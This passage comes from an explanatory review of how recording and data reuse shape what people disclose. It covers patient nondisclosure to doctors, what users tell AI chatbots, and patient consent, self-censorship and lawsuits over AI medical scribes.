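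### From silence to harm

The most obvious danger is a wrong or missed diagnosis. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient drinks heavily may spend months treating insomnia or high blood pressure without finding the cause. Prescriptions can cause harm sooner, because a patient who takes a friend's opioid painkillers without mentioning it might get a sedative that is dangerous to combine with them. In Levy and colleagues' first article, 10% to 16% of respondents had deliberately not mentioned a medicine they took, and 9% to 14% had concealed taking somebody else's prescription.

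If a patient hides abuse, the doctor may treat a broken wrist and send the patient home without a safety plan, an agreed set of steps such as where to go and whom to call if the violence starts again. Withholding information can also delay treatment until an illness is harder to cure. Agaku and colleagues add that patients who conceal an infection, or travel that might have exposed them to one, may put other people at risk.

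The surveys measured whether patients withheld information, but didn't follow them to see who received the wrong drug or went back to a violent home. The US patient-safety agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Prevalence of and factors associated with patient nondisclosure of medically relevant information* (2019), appropriately says only that diagnostic errors and delays "may occur". Levy and colleagues found that people in worse health were somewhat more likely to have withheld something, but this isn't evidence that withholding made them ill, because sick people see more doctors and so have more chances to withhold something.

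The inference that withholding information harms patients is strongest for prescribing, because pharmacologists know which drugs are dangerous together. It is weaker for abuse, because a disclosure helps only if the clinician responds well, and most of the hotline callers whose disclosures had led to a mandatory report said that the report made things worse. To measure the harm, researchers would need to use another source, such as blood tests or pharmacy records, to find out what patients had withheld, and then compare their health with that of similar patients who had spoken up.

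### An illustrative calculation

This invented example shows why a clinic could lose disclosures without noticing. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are living with abuse, and 50 of these would tell the doctor if nobody were recording. The other 950 would say nothing about abuse. Since 50 of them are living with it, the chance that a silent patient is being abused is 50 in 950, or 5.3%.

Now suppose that recording deters a fifth of the patients who would have disclosed abuse. Then 40 disclose, and the clinic misses 60 abused patients instead of 50, an increase of 20%. Among the 960 patients who say nothing, the chance of abuse is 6.3%, up from 5.3%. A doctor seeing one patient who says that everything is fine at home would not notice a rise of one percentage point.

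Recording might also have benefits that offset this loss. If software takes the notes, the doctor can look at the patient instead of the keyboard, and a more attentive doctor may hear more. If recording cut disclosures from 50 to 40, a 20% loss, that attention would have to raise them by 25% to get back to 50, because the increase starts from a smaller number. In general, if recording deters a share *d* of disclosures, the benefit must raise the remainder by *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 5.3% for a 5% loss and 100% for a 50% loss.

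Even if the number of disclosures returned to its earlier level, they might not come from the same patients. The doctor's attention may encourage patients who had kept quiet out of shame to speak, while those who fear that a violent partner will find the recording stay silent. If the patients who stay silent are the ones in most danger, the clinic could record as many disclosures as before but prevent less harm.

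If recording reduced the share of all patients who disclose abuse from 5% to 4%, a study would need roughly 6,700 patients in each group, with and without recording, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

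## Chatbots as confidants since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon began to tell it and its competitors about their health, relationships and states of mind. In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA applies to clinics that keep patients' records, but seldom to companies that run general-purpose chatbots. Many people speak openly to chatbots despite the lasting record, which suggests that such records don't always keep people quiet. They might still say more if nobody kept the conversation.

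### What people type

Some of the earliest large-scale evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models. People could use the models for free and without an account if they agreed to let researchers collect and share whatever they typed. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) sampled 5,000 of the English conversations, each from a different internet address, and used GPT-4 to label the sensitive topics. GPT-4 labelled 6.3% of the sample as sexual, 4.1% as health care, 3.3% as personal relationships and 2.0% as emotions or mental health. One person asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, and another wrote about feeling lonely during their parents' divorce.

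These percentages don't show how many people disclosed something about themselves. Much of the sexual material was fiction that users asked the model to write. A question about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia counted as health care, whether or not the person took steroids. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people chose WildChat to hide activity that could have got them banned from OpenAI's service, so the sample may contain more sensitive material than ordinary chatbot conversations do.

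WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations shared before they started typing, so a consent screen doesn't stop everyone from disclosing sensitive things. But there was no comparison group without such an agreement. Some people may have left when they saw the consent screen, others may have stayed and said less, and many probably clicked without reading it.

A later paper, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people commonly discuss sensitive topics with chatbots. Of 300 American ChatGPT users surveyed, 47% said they discussed health or wellness with it, 35% personal finances and 13% legal guidance. This survey too measured topics rather than sensitive disclosures, since a question about vitamins and an account of suicidal thoughts would both count as health.

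### What users know and what worries them

In the same survey, 82% rated conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts. On average, respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private. Tran and colleagues see a stark disconnect between these concerns and people's behavior.

The two percentages are weaker evidence of a disconnect than they look. If 82% of respondents rated chats as sensitive and 47% discussed health, at least 29% must have done both, and the share could be as high as 47%. Even these people may be consistent, since somebody who has told a chatbot about a miscarriage has good reason to call the conversation sensitive. The doubts about privacy are stronger evidence, because they suggest that some people talked while expecting that others might see what they wrote.

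Tran and colleagues studied what users object to by giving each of them 30 short invented scenarios in which somebody had shared the user's ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios randomly varied seven details, including who received the conversations, for what purpose and whether the user had consented. Users found the sharing more appropriate and less worrying if they had consented or if the conversations were anonymised or had identifying details removed. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was training AI models, research or advertising.

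The psychiatric outpatients in Pittsburgh, by contrast, had cared a great deal about who would find out. But the vignettes did not include employers, relatives or courts as recipients, so they left out several of the audiences those patients minded most. They also measured opinions about sharing existing conversations, not what people would type if they expected their conversations to be shared.

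In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a month. The invitation did not mention privacy. Mentioning it might have attracted people who already cared about it. Of those surveyed, 76% had heard that companies use chats to train models, but only 40% had heard that a company's staff may read them. More than a third (36%) wrongly believed that opting out of training would also remove whatever a model had already learned from their chats, and almost half expected that deleting their chats would do this within a few days. Only 15 people had opted out of training, although 61 knew they could.

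On a five-point scale, only 9% of respondents chose one of the top two levels of concern about training, compared with 25% for staff reading chats, 29% for the authorities using chats as evidence in a criminal investigation, and 52% for companies selling information about a user's health to advertisers. Training was therefore the practice that most people knew about and the one that worried them least, perhaps because its harm is hard to picture. The scenarios described "a user" rather than the respondent, though, and a respondent who deals drugs would presumably be more concerned about police reading a stranger's chats than one with nothing to hide.

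Malki and colleagues also asked what people would share if a task required it, and 21% were not at all willing to share their health or medical history, 33% their personal life and relationships, and 93% their bank details. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) heard similar concerns from 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Some worried more about credit card numbers than about their feelings, which they thought nobody could exploit.

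Seven of the 21 thought laws such as HIPAA protected these conversations. One woman had always signed confidentiality documents with her therapists and assumed the terms she accepted for ChatGPT contained the same promise. People with this belief have little reason to hold back, so their openness doesn't show what they would say if they knew the conversations lacked this protection. They resemble the adolescents in the 1981 thesis, who mostly took confidentiality for granted.

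### Letting people edit what they said

A few researchers have run experiments that change something about the conversation, rather than only asking people about it. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews, including whether they had hidden it. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group submitted the conversation as it was. Another could edit the transcript freely before submitting it. For the third, software also underlined identifying details, such as names, places and dates, and offered to replace each one with a label or something vaguer.

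With the software's help, participants cut identifying details by 41%, to 0.11 per message. Free editing raised them by about 3%, to 0.26 per message, because some people added to their answers. The group that could not edit had 0.25. Yet the two editing groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, at 4.1 and 3.9 out of five. This difference between feeling and behaviour shows that a sense of control is a poor guide to how much people have protected themselves.

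Li and colleagues conclude that people share more than they would if they were fully aware of doing so. That may be right, but accepting a suggestion takes one click, and a red underline implies something needs fixing. Participants could also have withheld their original transcripts from the researchers without losing any pay, but all of them shared the originals. Anyone seriously worried about the researchers would have refused. The edits may therefore show how people respond to an easy suggestion more than what they feared.

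The third group may also have been more careful from the beginning. If editing removed 41% of the identifying details and left 0.11 per message, participants must have originally typed about 0.18 per message, roughly a quarter fewer than the group that could not edit. They knew before the interview that software would check the transcript for private information, which may have made them more cautious. But the groups may also have differed by chance, and the calculation depends on averages that may not be exactly comparable.

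People can remove names and dates and still disclose the substance. Someone can replace an employer's name with a label, for example, and still admit that they cheated in the interview. The experiment also didn't vary who would read the conversation. Li and colleagues told participants that OpenAI, whose models ran the chatbot, would not train on their data.

### A robot that repeated other people's conversations

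Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, came closer to testing reuse, though by accident. They were studying whether people open up to a robot that talks about itself. Fifty people, mostly university students and staff, sorted plastic pipe fittings for about 17 minutes next to a robot arm that made small talk. With a randomly chosen half, the robot said little about itself. With the others, it kept bringing up its past experiences, mainly conversations with earlier people that the researchers had invented.

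Participants disclosed less to the robot that repeated conversations, although they talked just as much. Earlier studies had instead found that people respond to a machine's disclosures with their own. Two raters scored each of the participants' remarks for how personal it was. The estimated coefficient of −0.46 means that the odds of a more personal remark were about 37% lower (e^−0.46 ≈ 0.63). If the statistical model was set up in the usual way, this gap applies to remarks that people volunteered, and a second coefficient of 0.45 almost cancels it for answers to something the robot had just said. People apparently still answered when the robot prompted them, but offered less on their own.

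One participant explained that they expected the robot to repeat their words to another worker, "so I didn't say anything afterwards". Pineda and colleagues also offer two explanations unrelated to privacy. Personal stories may seem out of place coming from an industrial robot arm, and some participants found the conversation insincere. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing this robot with one that tells as many stories about itself but never mentions what earlier users said.

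The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and the conversations were about hobbies and how the day was going. Still, the experiment measured behaviour, and the robot appeared to reuse people's words in front of them, which is harder to ignore than a privacy notice about possible reuse by a company.

### A privacy policy read aloud

*Do Privacy Policies Matter?*, Manu Gautam's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology (2025), tested whether hearing a privacy policy affects people's willingness to disclose to a voice chatbot for mental health. Gautam showed the chatbot to 26 people from his own and his participants' networks. Half of them first heard a summary of a privacy policy based on that of Woebot, a mental health chatbot. Participants then rated how willing they would be to answer nine questions of varying intimacy, without answering them. They were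 less willing to answer the most sensitive questions, but hearing the policy summary made no significant difference.

This is almost no evidence that privacy policies don't matter. Gautam calculated that he needed 204 participants and presented the analysis as a demonstration. With 13 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect on fear of judgement in the virtual interviewer experiment. The policy also did not significantly improve people's understanding of privacy, so they may not have taken it in. And a policy contains both reassuring and worrying information, which could have opposite effects on how much people disclose.

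None of these three experiments compared users who were told that staff would read their chats, or that a company would train a model on them, with users who were told that this would not happen. That comparison is needed to measure the effect of human review or training reuse. Researchers could do this honestly by reading one group's conversations and not the other's. They would need to give both groups notices of the same length and count the people who left after reading theirs. They would also need separate groups for review and training, because the British survey suggests that people care more about review.

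### Other people with the password

Some users worry about a colleague or a sister reading their chats. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared paid chatbot accounts, most often with family, friends or coworkers, and interviewed 36 people about sharing. People who share an account can usually open each other's conversations. The researchers coded 91 statements from respondents about the unwritten rules of sharing, and 57 were about privacy, such as not reading other people's chats.

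People often broke these rules. Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted looking at someone else's conversations. One parent found what a child had written about their feelings after a scolding. Another interviewee had asked the chatbot whether their girlfriend was at fault in an argument, and the girlfriend read the conversation and objected.

Users expected this, so they held back. Some wrote more formally, avoided personal subjects or deleted conversations afterwards. One considered asking for a horoscope-style reading based on a birthdate but decided against it. A few preferred to share an account with strangers because they would be more embarrassed if a friend read their conversations. This fits Blair and colleagues' account of sensitivity bias, in which it matters who might learn the answer.

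The study has no comparison group and relies on what people said about their own behaviour. A drop in disclosure on one account can also be misleading, because some interviewees opened a separate free account for private questions. This hid their words from co-users but not from the company. For someone with a violent partner, whether the partner can read the conversation could matter far more than whether the company trains a model on it, and opting out of training would not prevent the partner from reading it.

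### Whether there is a privacy paradox

When people worry about privacy but disclose anyway, researchers often call it the "privacy paradox". One explanation is that people decide the benefits of disclosure outweigh the risks. Others are that they don't understand the risks, have nowhere else to turn, or respond to a chatbot that seems to understand them.

Part of the gap comes from whom researchers study. Suppose 100 people are very worried about privacy, and 70 of them therefore never confide in a chatbot. A survey of people who do confide in one will reach only the other 30, all of whom will seem to ignore their own worries. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed only people who used a chatbot for mental health support at least monthly, so anyone whom fear had kept away was missing from the study, like the patients who refused to be filmed.

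The gap also shrinks when researchers ask what users leave out. Ten of Kwesi and colleagues' 21 interviewees withheld or disguised details, or took technical precautions. One asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old woman in a book. Another shared most of her thoughts once she had removed anything that could identify her. Worry affected how these people used chatbots, but a researcher who searched their conversations for mentions of mental health would have counted them as disclosing. The precautions made several of them more comfortable talking about their feelings, so hiding identifying details may have led them to disclose more of everything else.

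Ignorance explains some of the remaining disclosure. Most of the British users had not heard that staff could read their chats, many misunderstood how deletion works, and some of the American interviewees believed in a legal protection that didn't exist. But three quarters of the British users knew that chats were reused for training and few minded, so ignorance can't explain why people disclose despite that reuse. A notice about training alone would therefore probably have little effect on disclosure, while a notice about staff reading chats might have more.

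People who understand the risk may be as worried as anyone else but still confide in chatbots because they lack alternatives. About half of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees said that professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and followed some of them for several months. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Others had friends but did not want to burden them.

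If people confide in chatbots because they lack alternatives, those with access to affordable, confidential help should tell chatbots less than equally worried people without it. Vecchione and colleagues did not make that comparison, but some of their interviewees preferred a chatbot even to people who were available, because they felt no shame in front of it.

Their interviews also suggest that people may not weigh the risks and benefits at all. Most participants had started with work or study tasks and drifted into personal subjects over time. One noticed this only when a conversation became upsetting. If participants considered the privacy risk when asking for help with a task such as writing an email, they may not have reconsidered it when they moved on to a subject like divorce.

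Kwesi and colleagues heard two more reasons for disclosing, each from five people. One was resignation, because they thought companies would get their data whatever they did. The other was a wish to help. One participant hoped her conversations would be used for training so that AI could spare other people what she had gone through, which made training reuse a reason for her to say more. If a training notice silenced some people and encouraged others, an experiment that compared only averages could find no effect.

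### When a chatbot seems to understand

Perceived empathy may also lead people to disclose more. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had felt that a chatbot was empathetic. Almost all said they shared more when they felt this, including details about grief and trauma. Most did nothing to protect their privacy in these conversations, though a few avoided voice chats because they thought it was easier to get carried away when speaking.

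Almost all the interviewees regarded the chatbot's empathy as simulated, but they valued responses that seemed to grasp their situation. One had talked to a chatbot about her father's death and found it comforting that it remembered their earlier conversations. The same kind of memory made Pineda and colleagues' robot seem indiscreet, but she welcomed it, presumably because the chatbot was repeating her own words to her and not somebody else's.

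These accounts can't establish that empathy caused the disclosure. Disclosure may instead prompt the empathy, because a chatbot has more to respond to once somebody has mentioned a death. Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot, which leaves out anyone who found the same responses false or irritating. They cite experiments by Lee and others in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings, but Pineda and colleagues' result shows that this doesn't always work. A lack of real empathy can also help. One interviewee found it easier to say embarrassing things because ChatGPT was only a computer program.

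Users who don't know how a chatbot handles their data may trust it more if it seems empathetic. One man said he would tell more to a chatbot designed to be empathetic, because he would assume that its makers had made security a priority. With ChatGPT, he assumed that the company would use his words for training and that somebody might read them, which "makes me less likely to share those deeply personal details". This is one person's self-report, and he named training and human review together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. His assumption about the empathetic chatbot was based only on its purpose and manner. If other users assume the same, a sympathetic chatbot will encourage them to disclose more without protecting them any better.

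## AI scribes since 2024: consent and what patients say they would withhold

Patients often first hear about an AI scribe when a clinician is about to turn it on, whereas people choose to open a chatbot. Patients then have a few seconds to decide whether to agree, in front of someone whose help they want. Surveys suggest that many would agree but withhold information, and that fewer would agree if they knew more about where the recording goes.

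### Half would censor themselves about illicit activity

In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) asked patients topic by topic what they would hold back. They studied NYU Langone, a New York hospital group that was piloting scribes in 2024. They contacted 34 clinicians from the pilot, and 18 let them watch visits and answered questions afterwards. They recruited patients separately through Dscout, an app that pays people to take part in research, and screened for NYU Langone patients who said a clinician had already used a scribe with them. Of these patients, 103 completed an anonymous 60-minute survey for $30 each.

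In the survey, patients described visits they remembered and said how they would react in hypothetical scenarios. Most (74.8%) were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, and 63.1% expected no change in their behaviour at a routine physical examination. But 35.0% expected to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 40.8% when discussing sexual health and 51.5% when discussing illicit activity. The mental health figure matters more as scribes spread, and The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly use AI to record conversations.

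Patients can be comfortable with a scribe and still hold back in front of one. Of 103 patients, 77 were comfortable and 53 said they would censor themselves about illicit activity, so at least 27 must have been in both groups.

These figures measure only what people say they would withhold. Lawrence and colleagues asked everyone about illicit activity, presumably including many people with none to report. If 20 of the 103 used illegal drugs, the 53 who expected to censor themselves could include all of the drug users or none of them. Some people might also have kept quiet without a scribe, as many psychiatric patients in the Polish drug survey did.

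The sample was also small and unusual. Each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, 82% of the patients had a college degree, and almost half had household incomes of at least $100,000. The order of the topics is more believable than the exact figures, because disclosing illicit activity carries a legal risk as well as embarrassment.

Eighty patients (77.7%) wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks, but at least 27 of them did not expect to censor themselves on the subject. An honest answer might reassure some of the 80 and silence others. Their doctors would have struggled to give one, because many were unsure how the data were stored and some worried about whether the recordings could end up in court.

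### Short and long consent wording

Lawrence and colleagues also compared two consent wordings. Of 103 patients, 84 (81.6%) agreed after a brief wording with basic information about the tool, and 57 (55.3%) agreed after an expanded wording that described the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement. The same patients apparently answered both versions, since both percentages are out of all 103, and Lawrence and colleagues describe no random assignment.

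This means at least 27 people went from yes to no, almost a third of those who had agreed to the brief wording. The same patients answered both versions, so differences between groups can't explain the drop. But patients who read a second, longer version may guess that the added details are supposed to matter. A fairer test would give each patient only one version, chosen at random.

The expanded wording also changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show which of them put people off. The company's role may have mattered most, since 59.2% did not want their data shared with the scribe's vendor. Length may also have mattered, as it did when Singer, Hippler and Schwarz compared long and short assurances of confidentiality.

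Even with these flaws, the result is a problem for clinics that rely on a short script. Nearly all the patients said their decision would depend on how the clinic used the audio (96.1%), where it went (96.1%) and who had access to it (98.1%). A patient who agrees to a doctor's note-taking tool without hearing any of this may not have agreed to a company storing their voice.

More detailed consent wording could increase or reduce disclosure. Some patients who now agree to the scribe and then censor themselves might refuse it and speak openly to a doctor who takes notes by hand. Others, who now speak freely because nobody has told them where the audio goes, might start to hold back. The survey doesn't show which group is larger.

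In practice, very few patients refuse. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, where clinics notified patients with signs or a spoken explanation and fewer than 0.5% refused over about 2.5 million uses. In the New York survey, 18.4% did not agree even to the brief wording. One reason for the gap is that refusing is easier in a survey than in a clinic, where a patient has to speak up to object to a sign or turn down a doctor in person. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one of the New York doctors asked. The low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that patients, unlike XY, are happy to be recorded.

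### Why other surveys give different figures

*Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) surveyed 55 people in the waiting room of a hospital fracture clinic in England. Of the 54 who answered the question, 29.6% agreed that they would be less open about their concerns with a scribe present, 44.4% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 29.6% runs from about 17% to 42%. That range includes the New York figures for mental health and sexual health, so the two surveys may not disagree.

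The question was also different, because Kathiramalai and colleagues asked about concerns in general. Most people with a broken ankle have little reason to hide how they broke it. A few patients at any fracture clinic may have injuries from a violent partner, but an average over 54 people can't show what those few would do. Only six respondents said they understood the technology very well, and fewer than half were sure they had heard of it, so many of them were guessing about an unfamiliar tool. The New York patients had at least reported some experience with such a tool.

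A much larger survey is less informative about candour because its published results include no question about withholding. For *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues emailed a survey to 9,171 primary care patients at UC Davis Health in California in early 2024, before the health system introduced a scribe. Of the 1,893 who completed it, 48% expected the scribe to improve visits, 33% were neutral and 19% expected it to make them worse. The closest evidence on withholding is in the written comments about concerns, of which 15% mentioned privacy and security and 13% mentioned being recorded.

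Only 21% of the patients responded, and 87% of respondents were over 50, compared with about 45% of all the clinics' patients. Among respondents aged 50 or under, 24% were negative, compared with 18% of those over 50. Reweighting the answers to match the clinics' age mix raises the negative share only from 19% to about 22%. The patients who didn't respond could change the result more. If they were twice as likely as respondents to be negative, the overall negative share would be about 34%.

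What patients know also affects their answers. Leiserowitz and colleagues told patients that a device like a mobile phone would listen and write notes, which the doctor would review. Like the brief wording in New York, this description did not mention an outside company or how long the audio would be kept. They cite the 81.6% agreement in New York to support their own results, but do not mention the drop to 55.3%.

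Surveys after real visits can also leave out privacy and trust. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, one of the largest such surveys, did not ask about either. Most respondents found the tool helpful and wanted it at future visits, but most were 70 or older, and the response rate is unknown.

### Asking once, every time or not at all

In the fracture clinic, 24 people wanted to give consent every time a clinician used a scribe, 12 wanted to give it at every visit, and only six wanted to give it once for all future visits. Another 12 did not want AI used at all, and 13 said they would rather not be told about it, so no single practice would suit everyone.

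Official guidance varies just as much. Under NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, organisations can rely on implied rather than explicit consent when a scribe supports a patient's own care, provided they inform patients and let them object. The Information Commissioner's Office and the National Data Guardian contributed to this guidance, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

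Other authorities ask for more or less than this. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) compared 74 official documents from several countries, 13 of which directly addressed scribes. Australia's health safety commission accepts waiting-room posters as a way of informing patients. The privacy commissioner of Saskatchewan, Canada, expects clinics to obtain and document express written consent.

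Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants consent to be separate from other paperwork, repeated and revocable. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she says in EPIC's news post *The Mercury News* (2026). The best argument for asking again is that patients can't foresee what they will need to say. Someone who agreed to a scribe at a visit for a sore throat may come back a year later to talk about a violent husband.

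The main argument against asking for consent is the time it takes. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), a Toronto doctor said that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit. Asking can also alarm patients, and a New York doctor reported that the question itself made some of them suspicious.

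Lawrence and colleagues suggest notifying patients before the visit and confirming their choice in the room. This fits the preferences of patients in California, 43% of whom wanted to hear about the scribe when they made the appointment. Lawrence and colleagues also raise the possibility of partial consent, in which a patient accepts a scribe for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. That would work for a planned assessment but not for a subject that comes up unexpectedly at the end of a check-up.

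The right to refuse an AI scribe also depends on somebody having time to write the notes. Ontario's privacy commissioner requires clinics to give the same or similar care to patients who refuse, and Saskatchewan's asks whether staff are available to take notes by hand. Atiku found that few documents specify who will take notes when a patient refuses. If a doctor no longer sets aside time to type notes, patients who refuse may feel they are making the doctor's day longer.

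### Pausing the scribe and deleting the audio

In the health magazine POZ, Eric Boose, a doctor at the Cleveland Clinic, tells patients that they are free to request a pause in the recording whenever they like, above all before they raise a sensitive subject. A pause lets them speak without being recorded and without refusing the scribe altogether.

Seven of the 17 family doctors interviewed by Huang and colleagues described patients who seemed to reconsider what to disclose because of the AI scribe. One patient had agreed to it but later asked the doctor to turn it off. Another did not want a very sensitive problem recorded, even though the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought this patient objected to anyone else forming an opinion or writing a note about him, a concern that deleting the audio would not have resolved.

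These are doctors' impressions, and doctors notice patients who ask for a pause more easily than those who change the subject. Pausing also helps most when a patient has already decided to disclose, because someone still unsure whether to mention abuse would first have to announce that something sensitive is coming.

Some clinicians avoid the problem by leaving the scribe off. One Toronto doctor usually didn't mention the scribe at very sensitive appointments with patients who were new to it, and some in New York relied on a "gut feeling" about who would object. A clinician quoted in *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* worried that patients with eating disorders would be less open, and at first chose carefully whom to ask, but later concluded that the scribe "hasn't been a barrier". This is mildly reassuring, but if clinicians use scribes mainly with patients who seem relaxed,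 their good experiences are weak evidence of how other patients would respond.

Rules on deleting audio differ too. Atiku reports that, under official guidance, clinics in Manitoba should set retention to 30 days, while NHS Scotland expects automatic deletion unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep the data. One New York doctor was uncomfortable to learn that a product team would store data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology. Deleting the audio would not remove what the company had already learned from it. Hospitals can't easily make recordings anonymous either, because software can identify people by their voices. Ontario's privacy commissioner warns that removing identity from a voice recording may be "virtually impossible".

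Patients may not be able to check the audio while it exists. In 2026, a Washington state judge treated exam-room audio as an administrative aid, similar to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The ruling is one of the first of its kind in the country, and other courts may disagree.

### Lawsuits over recording without consent

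In November 2025 a patient named Jose Saucedo brought a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports Saucedo's claim that he learned an AI scribe had recorded his July appointment only when he read his notes. According to the notes, he had been told about the recording and had consented, which he denies. He also says the clinic apologised and told him that the audio could stay on the servers of Abridge, the scribe's maker, for about a month. Sharp has declined to comment.

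The suit relies on California law, which requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. According to the HIPAA Journal, HIPAA does not require patients' consent for a scribe if the clinic has a suitable contract with the vendor. A hospital could therefore comply with HIPAA and still break state law. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients and, according to ArcaMax, cites damages of $5,000 per violation. At one violation per patient, damages would total at least $500 million.

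In April 2026, according to TechTarget, patients brought similar suits against two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over their use of Abridge. Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for requesting consent, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, so the dispute is partly about whether clinicians used it. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a similar suit in Pennsylvania under the state's wiretapping law.

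A lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio concerns training reuse as well as recording. Van Alstin, in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports claims that Abridge used recordings of children and their families to improve its products, and that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent for this. The parent who sued has two children who have been patients there, including for mental health care, and says nobody mentioned the scribe. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

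If Saucedo is right about his notes, a study that used patients' charts to measure consent would count him as having agreed, and would overstate how many people knowingly accept a scribe.

A patient can't hold back because of a recording they don't know about. Any effect would come later, when patients who have read about secret recordings wonder whether their own doctor is recording them. Some of these patients will be at clinics that don't use a scribe. If they say less there too, comparing visits with and without scribes will underestimate how much recording has changed what patients disclose.

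## AI scribes since 2024: what was observed in real visits

Half of the New York patients expected to censor themselves about illicit activity in front of an AI scribe, but nobody seems to have directly measured whether patients do so in real visits. Most researchers who study scribes in use want to know whether the scribes save doctors time. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on how to evaluate scribes, lists communication between patients and clinicians among the things evaluations haven't measured, and treats the possibility that scribes harm it as a hypothesis to test. The limited evidence on disclosure comes from studies mainly about other questions.

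### Patients who didn't notice the microphone

*Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 Dutch GPs who had never used a scribe. The researchers observed 264 consultations without one, gave the GPs two weeks to practise, and then observed 271 more with the scribe available. Patients rated the visit on a questionnaire that included a five-point scale for the absence of communication barriers. The average rating on that scale was 0.03 points lower in the scribe period (95% confidence interval from 0.22 lower to 0.17 higher).

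This makes a large effect on most patients unlikely, but a serious effect on a few is still possible. The average would fall by 0.22 points if one patient in 18 went from the best score to the worst and nobody else changed. The questionnaire was also the main source of missing data, and it asked about communication in general, so a patient who liked the doctor but didn't mention their drinking could still have given the best score. The same problem affects *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, which found no change in patients' satisfaction scores at one medical group.

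Van Linschoten and colleagues also interviewed 48 patients from the scribe period. Most had not noticed the microphone or the software, although everyone in the study had given informed consent. Some GPs said they usually didn't explain the tool because explaining it took time.

This is a poor test of a chilling effect, because the average combines a few patients who could have reacted to the scribe with many who could not. If one patient in five noticed the scribe, and it lowered those patients' scores by half a point, the overall average would fall by only 0.1, well within the confidence interval. The result suggests that a clinic can introduce a scribe quietly without an obvious loss of openness, but this may last only while patients are unaware of it. Similarly, delaying a warning about mandatory reporting preserves disclosure only until clients hear it.

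Other features of the study also made an effect harder to find. An outside observer timed the consultations in both periods, so conversations in the first period were not entirely private either. The scribe converted speech to text without storing the audio or the transcript, so patients had much less reason to fear a permanent record. The GPs had volunteered to try the scribe, and most of their practices had few patients from deprived areas.

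In the interviews, most patients and GPs thought the scribe could discourage people from talking about subjects like domestic violence, addiction or mental illness. But most patients said they felt no such barrier themselves. A few said they already found psychological problems hard to discuss and that the scribe might make it slightly harder. It is unclear from the interviews whether patients were attributing their own reluctance to others, as people sometimes do because it is less awkward than admitting it, or assuming, as people also tend to, that others are more easily influenced than they are. The researchers also recorded the interviews, so anyone who strongly disliked being recorded had a reason to decline.

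### What a note can show about a conversation

In the scribe period, the Dutch notes contained 12% more of the details that patients typically describe, such as where a pain is and when it started. They contained 20% fewer physical examination findings and measurements, such as pulse and temperature (ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.92). Van Linschoten and colleagues called the first group "signs" and the second "symptoms", the reverse of normal medical usage, so the drop in "symptoms" does not show a chilling effect.

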